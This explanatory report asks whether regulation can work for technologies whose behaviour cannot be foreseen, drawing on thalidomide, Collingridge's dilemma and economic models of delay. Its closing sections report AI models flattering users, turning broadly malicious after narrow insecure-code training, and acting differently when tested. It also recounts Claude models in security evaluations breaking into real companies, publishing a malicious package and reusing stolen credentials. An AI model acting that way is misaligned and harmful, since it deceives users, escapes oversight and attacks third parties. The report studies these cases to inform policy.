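# Can Regulation Work for Technologies Whose Behavior Cannot Be Predicted Before Deployment?

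## The question and the four ways to regulate

Some products do things after release that their makers did not foresee. Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957, is one of the best-documented cases. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company's animal tests had shown sedation and no significant death rate even at high doses. Its leaflets recommended the drug to pregnant women, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In 1961 two physicians, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently confirmed that it was causing severe birth defects. By then, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015), companies had marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. It damaged the limbs, eyes, ears or internal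 organs of more than 10,000 children.

Laboratories then usually screened drugs on mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, and the embryo is vulnerable for only about two weeks, from day 20 to day 36 after fertilization. A test of how well adult mice tolerated the drug was therefore unlikely to reveal the danger. It is still disputed whether Grünenthal should have found it anyway. The company maintains that it tested to the standards of the time, and nobody has settled exactly which tests it ran or when it learned of the harm. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* notes that West Germany had no effective drug law or oversight to compel the company to look further. The United States required approval before a drug could be sold, so a regulator's doubts were enough to block thalidomide there. Frances Kelsey, a physician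 at the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, withheld approval under pressure to grant it. She did not know what thalidomide does to an embryo, but reports of nerve damage in patients troubled her, and she was uneasy about its use in pregnancy.

Advanced AI has led legislators to ask whether regulation can work for a technology whose behavior nobody can predict before its release. Here, behavior is "unpredictable" only if the developer could not have forecast it before release using the best methods available. Thalidomide's danger surprised its maker, but it was not unpredictable in this sense if a competent laboratory of the 1950s could have caught it by testing pregnant rabbits. Some people infer from unpredictability that rules are pointless, and others that society should hold the technology back. Both inferences depend on what each kind of rule requires a regulator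 to know.

### Why trained AI models are hard to predict

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because someone typed that rate in, and an inspector can find that line in the code. Nobody writes such rules for a modern AI model. The model is a neural network, made up of millions or billions of simple computing units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Developers run a training procedure that gradually adjusts these units to reduce the network's errors on a huge collection of examples. The result is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that produce the model's behavior, but reading them does not show what the model will do with a given request. Coglianese (2023) writes in *Regulating Machine Learning* that the results of machine learning are harder to interpret and explain than those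 of other statistical tools. Coglianese and Crum (2025) add in *Leashes, not guardrails* that changes in a network's configuration, or in how developers prepare its data, can make its performance fluctuate widely.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why general-purpose models are harder to test than models built for one task. Developers of a model that scores loan applications can set aside past cases with known outcomes, run the model on them and count its mistakes. A language model learns by filling in missing words in enormous amounts of text, and the internal representation of language it forms is useful for many other tasks. The same model can draft a contract, debug a program or write a children's story without being trained specifically for any of these. Its developers therefore have no single task to test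 it on, and they cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing that it has or will have them and being able to change it. We seldom have both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

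Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have anticipated smog or the effects of lead in gasoline. By 1980 the damage was obvious, but cities, industries and habits had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing much else. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, which is that some people gain an interest in keeping a widely used technology as it is. Lawyers use a related term, the pacing problem, for legal institutions' inability to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

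Writers on technology policy cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, as Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was hopeless, so he favored decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they undo it. He advised keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on one. By the same logic, many small installations are preferable to a few very large ones.

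Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody foresaw the pollution or had the means to measure it. Without some ability to predict, people can't tell how to apply the advice to stay flexible in a particular case. This is a good objection to flexibility at any price. It is weaker against a more modest version of the advice, because people can often judge roughly how bad a mistake could be without knowing which mistake they will make. Croy reaches a similar conclusion, that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

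Experience since 1980 has also been better than the bleakest form of the dilemma would suggest. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of the dilemma, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of risk management, even though no one could fully calculate the risks of rare accidents. Engineers built in several independent layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems and learned from minor failures. The same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

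### Four forms of regulation

Law can act at either of Collingridge's two moments. A maker must meet a before-release (*ex ante*) rule before anyone may use or sell the product, as with the licensing of medicines. An after-release (*ex post*) rule applies once the product is in use, often after it has hurt someone. The main forms of these rules are design standards, staged release, liability and post-market surveillance, and some apply both before and after release.

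A design standard prescribes how a maker must build a product or its safeguards. Wiring codes, for example, require a fuse or circuit breaker on every household circuit. Their drafters don't need to predict which appliance will fail or why, because the fuse or breaker cuts the current whatever caused the overload. Other design standards depend much more on foresight. Coglianese and Crum point out that an AI model barred from using race as an input can still learn to discriminate from data that correlate with race, such as zip codes. Drafters would have to foresee this to write an effective ban on using race.

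A performance standard sets a measured result, such as the distance within which a car must stop, and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. The regulator has to know which result matters and how to measure it. Coglianese and Crum consider performance standards reasonable for AI with a narrow job, such as an AI-assisted brake, but much harder to use for general-purpose models. For AI in general they favor management-based rules, which require a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and show that it did. Food-safety law regulates many factories this way. The regulator then needs to know less about the product but a good deal about the firm, above all whether it analyses its risks honestly and acts on what it finds.

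Staged release expands a product's users or uses in steps and requires evidence before each step. Many countries license young drivers this way, first with a supervisor in the car, then alone but with limits on night driving or passengers, and later without restrictions. The licensing office limits the drivers' exposure to risk while it finds out which of them will crash, instead of trying to predict this in advance.

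Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for harm pay for it. Suppose a dog bites a visitor. Under negligence, the owner pays only if reasonable care would have prevented the bite, which normally means the owner had some reason to expect it. Under strict liability, which many places apply to dogs, the owner pays even if he was careful and the dog had always been gentle. A victim of unforeseen harm may therefore be compensated only under strict liability.

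Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and analysis of evidence of harm from products in use. A road-safety agency does this when it gathers drivers' complaints and notices that one model's airbags are failing. To order a recall, the agency also needs a withdrawal power, which is the legal authority to suspend, recall or ban a product already on the market. Thalidomide had no surveillance system, and warnings depended on individual doctors. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes how one of them, Leslie Florence, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about tingling, cold feet and night cramps in long-term users, which subsided when the patients stopped taking the drug.

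What a regulator or court must know, and by when, differs a great deal between the forms:

| Form | What the regulator or court must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Which features or safeguards limit harm. For a safeguard like a fuse, the kind of harm to contain, though not its trigger | Before release |
| Staged release | How much harm the present stage could do, and what evidence would justify the next | Before the first stage, and again before each enlargement |
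| Liability | That the product caused the harm, and how large the loss was. Under negligence, also what a careful maker would have foreseen | After harm, although the prospect of paying has to influence the maker before release |
| Post-market surveillance | Which harms are occurring, how often, and whether the product is the cause | Continuously after release, early enough for a withdrawal to help |

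Only some of these entries require predicting what the product will do, but all require some kind of knowledge, which AI can also make hard to get.

### Why AI strains both kinds of rule

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave an early account that still frames much of the discussion. Scherer argues that rules applied before release struggle because of how people develop AI. The work can be discreet, needing little of the visible infrastructure that makes a reactor or chemical plant easy to detect. It can be diffuse, with contributors scattered across many places and legal systems. Developers may assemble a system from components that other people made without coordination, so the effects of the combination become clear only afterwards. Outsiders may also be unable to detect harmful features in the finished system, a problem Scherer calls opacity.

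Rules that apply only after release may fail when the maker could not have foreseen the harm. Scherer's example of unforeseen behavior is C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying breast cancer. In a large study, it found that the supportive tissue around a tumor was a better guide to the patient's prognosis than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to the prevailing medical view. This surprise was welcome, and developers have a commercial reason to build systems that reach solutions no human would have considered. They therefore intend their systems to surprise them, though not in any particular way, and a court may have to conclude that the maker could not have foreseen a specific harm. If the system keeps learning after its sale, a court might even treat its later experience as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the maker from liability, which would leave the victim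 without compensation. Scherer also worries that if the people responsible for a system can no longer stop it, or nobody can, a remedy that begins after the harm may come too late, particularly if the harm is catastrophic.

A commentary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, replies to Scherer's article that the foreseeability gap is a problem for negligence and that strict liability could fill it. It also suggests that the lack of an agreed definition of AI, another of Scherer's concerns, may not matter much, because governments regulate "energy" and "medicine" without defining either exactly. Scherer thought effective regulation was possible, partly because large corporations, which are easy to find, were taking over AI development. He proposed that an agency certify AI systems, with limited liability for the makers and operators of certified systems and strict liability for the rest.

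Scherer's expectation about corporations has held up for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few big companies build. It applies less well to models whose weights anyone can download. Training such a model may take a conspicuous data center, but the people who later adapt and run it can be as discreet and diffuse as he feared. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) adds that those who could help foresee harmful behavior currently have the least incentive to do so. Legislators have not waited for the courts. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes how lawmakers in the United States and the European Union turned to the tools of risk regulation for a technology that arguably strains the traditional liability model.

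### What it means for regulation to work

In this report, a rule works if it leaves less harm than there would have been without it, costs less than the harm it avoids, and doesn't need a correct forecast of the technology's behavior. The first two conditions resemble a test that Guha, Lawrence and colleagues propose in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They ask whether compliance is reasonably likely to reduce the targeted harm at a feasible cost, and whether anyone can comply. One of their examples is a duty to watermark AI output by embedding a hidden signal that identifies its origin. When they wrote, specialists disputed whether anybody could do this reliably for text. A legislature can still require it, but the rule will do little good if the technique fails.

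Whether a rule works depends on what would have happened without it, so a rule can work and still let some harm through. The benefits that people lose because of a rule count against it. Thalidomide now treats multiple myeloma and complications of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant, and a permanent worldwide ban would have denied these patients the drug. Such controls sometimes fail. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with others who did not know the danger, and Vargesson reports a new generation of children with thalidomide injuries, half a century after doctors identified the drug as the cause.

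Regulators can prevent a harm they have not correctly forecast, but they still need some knowledge to act on. Kelsey had reports of nerve damage, a reasonable worry about pregnancy, and the authority to refuse approval while the matter was unresolved. Her refusal protected American children from an injury she could not have described. A 1957 rule that just listed the side effects to test for would have protected them only if its drafters had thought to include birth defects.

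## Is unpredictability a reason not to regulate, or to wait?

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market without knowing what it did to an embryo. Some writers nevertheless conclude that lawmakers who cannot foresee a technology's behavior should leave it alone, at least for now. In its simplest form, their argument runs:

1. A rule prevents harm only if the people who write it can forecast how the technology will behave.
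2. Nobody can make that forecast for advanced AI.
3. Rules made now will therefore miss the harms that really occur, and will block uses that would have done good.

Howell (2024) gives a careful version of the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*. She starts from the difference between risk and uncertainty, which Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, traces to the economist Frank Knight. An insurer can calculate the odds of a risk, such as a house fire, but nobody can calculate the odds when there is uncertainty. European and American policy on AI relies on risk management, which means identifying what could go wrong, judging its likelihood and severity, and adding controls. Howell thinks this suits older software better than generative models, whose output varies endlessly and which people use in social systems that nobody fully understands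 either. Risk management cannot prevent an outcome that nobody could have identified in advance. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, together with ways of compensating victims, such as insurance. Insurance is an odd remedy for uncertainty, because an insurer who cannot estimate the odds will have trouble setting a premium, although a cap on payouts would help.

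Howell also thinks that lawmakers tend to regulate the previous technology. Her example, in Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), *Regulating AI*, is the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of a car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man with the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars once he was gone. She sees the same mistake in AI rules that target bias and deepfakes because earlier systems produced them.

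Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, criticizes laws that legislators expect to survive technical change without amendment. He argues that engineers can make a waterproof material because water always obeys the same physical laws, whereas AI has emergent properties, which appear in the whole system but which nobody could deduce from its parts. His best evidence is that European legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act while they were drafting it.

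Schrepel checked eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria for adaptability. About three quarters require some collection of data on their effects. But six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional, and under all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. He wants laws that officials can revise quickly, but would keep liability and fundamental rights in stable legislation. He objects to fixed technical rules, which gives little support to the case for having no rules.

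### The opposite conclusion

Other people conclude from the same ignorance that nobody should release the technology, which is a strong form of the precautionary principle. Howell, a critic of it, describes it as allowing an innovation only if someone can guarantee it will do no harm, or only in narrow, tested ways that keep harm below a set level. Weaker forms merely allow a regulator to act without waiting for proof of harm.

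The best argument for precaution is that a developer who releases a system nobody understands endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may get little of the benefit. It seems fair to make the developer show that the system is safe, rather than make the public show that it is dangerous. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines government scientists who report a substantial risk of enormous harm from a new technology but cannot put a precise number on it. Few people would want the head of the agency to wait for that number before acting. Tokson argues that policymakers should likewise address AI's future risks now, even though those risks are hard to quantify.

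The signatories of a 2023 open letter applied this reasoning to AI. They asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They objected to a race towards "unpredictable black-box models" and wanted safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A pause on training goes further than withholding a product, because it would stop developers from building the system.

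### What both conclusions leave out

Whether unpredictability justifies restricting a technology depends on how much harm is possible and whether anyone could undo it. Nobody can forecast what players will do in a new online game, but that is no reason to keep it off the market, because the worst likely result is some angry customers. If a laboratory makes a microbe that can spread by itself, not knowing how it would behave outdoors is a strong reason to contain it, because the harm could be severe and permanent. In debates about AI, people on each side often leave their assumptions about harm unstated. Those who would leave AI unregulated assume that its harms will be small enough to repair or compensate, while those who would ban it assume that at least one harm might be enormous and permanent, and likely enough to outweigh what people would lose from a ban.

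As evidence of how large the harm is, Howell cites a Stanford count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, which is tiny compared with the number of times people used it. But the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments, finds that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safeguards work.

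Advocates of a ban have a different problem, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and that catastrophe may still be very unlikely. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, examine how to assess AI regulation when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be close to existential, the conditions in which ordinary cost-benefit analysis has the most trouble. Legislators can still make rough distinctions between uses. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check can do less damage than the same model controlling an electricity grid, however unexpectedly it behaves in either role.

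### Which rules need a forecast

Howell and Schrepel both recommend some regulation, which suggests that not every rule requires predicting how a technology will behave. Rules that rely on a list of forbidden outputs or of side effects to test for do require it, and Howell's and Schrepel's arguments are strong against those rules.

Other rules limit harm whatever its cause. A daily limit on cash machine withdrawals, for example, caps the loss however a thief gets the card and its code. A regulator can similarly limit exposure to an AI system by restricting how many people use it, how much money it can move or what equipment it can operate. To set these limits, the regulator needs a rough idea of how much harm one user or one action could do. The limits give little protection if a single action could be catastrophic, or if anyone can copy the system and remove them.

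A duty to look for harm takes even less foresight. Lawmakers can require a company to record and report every death, serious injury or large financial loss that users connect with its product, without specifying the causes in advance. Such reporting will miss harms that nobody connects with the product, or that build up slowly.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause also requires no forecast, if the liability is strict. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing lines of technology with uncertain harms and finds that liability often does better than restrictions imposed beforehand. However, compensation cannot undo deaths, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

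Bengio and colleagues list several measures that can reduce some unexpected risks as well as expected ones, including controls on who has access, continuous monitoring and independent layers of defense. They find limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice. Still, a rule can prevent some harm even if regulators cannot forecast how a technology will behave. This does not settle whether a regulator should allow a release now or make everyone wait.

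### What a delay is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying a different problem, the development of wild land. The classic paper is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide later, and the flooding cannot be undone. The government does not yet know how much people will value the valley in future, but it will find out before the later decision. If it floods the valley now, it will find out too late to use the information.

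Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. Analysts had often replaced the uncertain future benefits by their average and chosen whatever looked best, and Fisher admits that he had done so himself. That procedure leaves out what the government gains by choosing after it knows more. If B₀ is the later benefit of an undeveloped valley, B₁ the later benefit of a developed one, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the gain is

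option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

The value of being able to postpone a decision is never negative, because someone who knows which choice is better can always do at least as well as someone who has to go by the averages. This is true even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise requires an opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, before it adjusts the usual cost-benefit rule.

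An example with simple numbers shows how much turns on this. A technology yields 10 a year for two years, in millions of dollars, say. With probability 0.1 it also does 60 of harm a year. On average, then, a year of use is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. Suppose that a year of use always reveals whether the technology is harmful, and ignore interest. The value of each choice depends on whether the regulator can withdraw the technology and on whether a year of study would reveal the truth without any use:

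| | The regulator can withdraw it | Nobody can undo the release |
|---|---|---|
| Study alone reveals the truth | Release now: 13. Wait a year: 9 | Release now: 8. Wait a year: 9 |
| Only use reveals the truth | Release now: 13. Wait a year: 4 | Release now: 8. Wait a year: 4 |

Releasing the technology and withdrawing it if it proves harmful is worth 4 in the first year. In the second year, the technology stays in use only if it is harmless, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 13. Waiting while scientists study it yields nothing in the first year and the same 9 in the second. So if withdrawal works, release is worth 4 more than waiting, even though study would have shown whether the technology was harmful, because waiting gives up the first year's expected benefit.

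An irreversible release is worth 4 in each year, or 8 in total, and waiting for the study is now better by 1, at 9. Waiting gives up 4 in the first year, but it removes a one-in-ten chance of being stuck in the second year with a technology that does 60 of harm for 10 of benefit, which is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. Fisher's formula gives the same option value, 5, because a regulator who has waited can expect 9 in the second year with the study's information and 4 without it.

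If regulators can learn how a technology behaves only from its use, a regulator who waits a year learns nothing by waiting. She still releases the technology blind, but for one year instead of two, and gets 4. Releasing it immediately is worth 8 even if the release is irreversible, so irreversibility alone is no reason to delay. The table also shows that the power to withdraw the technology raises the value of immediate release from 8 to 13, so in this example a legislature should be willing to spend up to 5 to create that power.

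### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt once the extra output it would get today exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, times the rate at which it would arrive, times the chance of being stuck with the new technology, times the long-run loss from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls, and more sectors should adopt.

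The best pace of adoption can be very slow. In an illustration by Acemoglu and Lensman, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not then switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes future output so valuable that the loss from a short delay is relatively small. If the damages are small, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead. Adoption also takes decades because, in their model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk only slightly. After 20 such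 years, the chance that a disaster is coming is still about 8%.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small enough. The regulator has to know roughly where a failure would do the most damage, but not what will fail. Acemoglu and Lensman see the EU's special treatment of high-risk uses of AI as an example of this approach.

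Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and models the case without it, where the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. If the regulator can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning then becomes a reason to speed it up. This can hold even when she expects a year of use to do more harm than good. Suppose the harm in the example above were 120 a year instead of 60. An average year of use would then lose 2, but a release that the regulator can withdraw would still be worth −2 + 9 = 7, while never releasing is worth 0. Once the possible harm passes 190 a year, the expected loss from a year of use exceeds the 9 that the knowledge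 is worth.

Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimist should slow down and a moderate pessimist may still want to start on a limited scale. For example, suppose a technology might cause harm of 90 a year that only use can reveal. Releasing it to everyone at once is worth 2, and waiting is worth 1. Releasing it to half the users is worth 3.5, because it gives an even chance of detecting the harm, if there is one, before the other half are exposed. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends small experiments, while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause.

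The right model depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests can show a lot about drugs and building materials, but he doubts that they can show as much when people change their behavior in response to a technology. A trial might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess without showing how teaching would adapt over several years. A social-media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test may have wider effects once everyone uses it. But testers don't need many users to check whether an AI model can help someone find weaknesses in software, though how much their tests can prove is a separate problem.

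Learning by use also works less well in practice than in a two-year example. Thalidomide's harm took years to discover, and withdrawing the drug did not help the children it had already injured. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Even when the developer keeps control, repairing a model that many businesses depend on disrupts those businesses. A regulator who allows a release to learn from it therefore needs to know beforehand that someone will look for harm and that she can act on what they find.

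### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by use long before these models. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he objected to the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that people who must know how everything will turn out can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have met that demand. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and correct the faults.

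Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, or preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, or recovering from dangers that nobody expected. People can imagine far more dangers than ever materialise, so a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it will need for the one it missed. He still wanted some anticipation, to guard against the most likely and most dangerous possibilities, and he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small number of AI models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so that one fault can affect all of them at once. Wildavsky's reasoning therefore supports limiting dependence on any one model.

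Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). By Short's account, he prefers anticipation only when people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it. Short thinks this goes too far. Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about how they are distributed, although the people injured by an error are often not the people who profit from the trial. In complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, a failure may also spread before anyone can respond. Some of the safety that Wildavsky credits to experience also came from governments that monitored public health, which was a form of anticipation.

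### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", which resembles Collingridge's dilemma. The best AI systems become noticeably more capable from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in their report, so they do not say which mistake is worse.

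Fisher's condition raises the question of where the evidence would come from. Waiting alone won't produce it, because developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up in training and their models' results on internal tests. A legislature that prefers to wait therefore has a reason to require reports of incidents and test results immediately, as several governments have begun to do. Similarly, a six-month pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed would have been useful only if the laboratories and outside experts had used it to gather evidence. Howell objects that reporting requirements are already a vast and unproductive burden on AI companies. That is a fair objection to reports that nobody reads, and lawmakers can partly address it by requiring only information that could change a decision.

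Companies also have reason to release a technology too early, and officials have reason to wait too long. Companies gain from an early release and bear only part of the harm. An official who approves a dangerous product will have to answer to its victims, but people who would have benefited from a product she held back may never know it, so it is safer for her to keep asking for more evidence even when she has enough. A legislature can reduce both problems by deciding, before anyone knows how the technology will turn out, what evidence would end the delay and by what date the agency must decide.

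## Finding out which behavior can be predicted

Before deciding whether to allow a release, a regulator needs to know which aspects of the product nobody can predict. People call AI unpredictable for at least five reasons, and a rule that works for one may be useless for another. Developers can check whether each reason applies to their product.

### Five kinds of unpredictability

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Testers can ask the same questions many times, then do the same with similar questions. If the share of bad answers barely changes, that share is predictable even though no single answer is, and a regulator can set a maximum for it.

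Other failures are so rare that tests miss them. Comparing the number of trials with the number of uses the developer expects shows whether this is likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give about one a day if it handles a million queries a day. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that such failures won't occur in use, and the regulator also needs to know how much damage one could do.

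New abilities can appear when a developer trains a model further or connects it to new tools. A model that cannot break into a computer today may be able to once it has a network scanner. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work developers do after a model's initial training. Testers can rerun the same tasks after every such change, using the best tools a user could plausibly add. If the results change, the earlier evidence no longer describes the product, so a rule that applies only to the first release will soon be out of date.

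People also find uses that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A developer can compare what early users do with the list of uses it tested. If many of them do something that is not on the list, the tests missed a common use. Laboratory work cannot replace this comparison, because it depends on what users choose to do.

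Finally, a model may behave differently in real use than in tests. Tests often lack the long conversations, live websites and persistent users that a model encounters after release, and models sometimes change their behavior when they detect signs of being tested. To check for a difference, the developer has to measure how often the same behavior occurs before and after release, using the same method. If the two rates differ, a regulator should not rely on a good test result alone.

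A developer cannot fairly call a behavior unpredictable if it skipped the relevant check, since the best available methods would have included that check. Some of the best-known surprises in AI do not count as unpredictable for this reason.

### What has surprised developers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had gone through the company's usual review. Results from the standard tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers, who spend time with each new model before launch, thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions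 and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had made the model too agreeable. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

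The sycophancy surprised OpenAI, but it was probably predictable. The company had discussed the risk, its published guidelines for the model discouraged such behavior, and it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A rule requiring the company to act on its testers' doubts, or at least investigate them, might have prevented the release even if nobody knew what was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good.

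A small amount of harmful training changed models in a way that was much harder to foresee. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so on more than 80% of new tasks. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazi ideology, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

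Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with a request for it added, for example for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. They suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters.

A result like this soon looks obvious, so the team surveyed people before publication without telling them what it had found. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the respondents to this "little survey" had not expected the result. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in much smaller models, describe it as highly unexpected to the experts in that survey.

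Later work has made emergent misalignment look less robust and a little more predictable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples had seemed to cure the models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of misalignment depends on who or what judges the answers and on which questions are asked, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviors. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity before narrow training could help predict which questions they would answer badly afterwards. A developer could hardly have foreseen emergent misalignment in 2024, but one that trains a model narrowly today knows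 to test for it. A law with a fixed list of required tests would leave out tests developed after it was written.

The most serious surprises happened during safety testing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by the AI company Anthropic on July 30, 2026, describes how its Claude models broke into the computers of three real organisations. A longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident, from January. In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

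One fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

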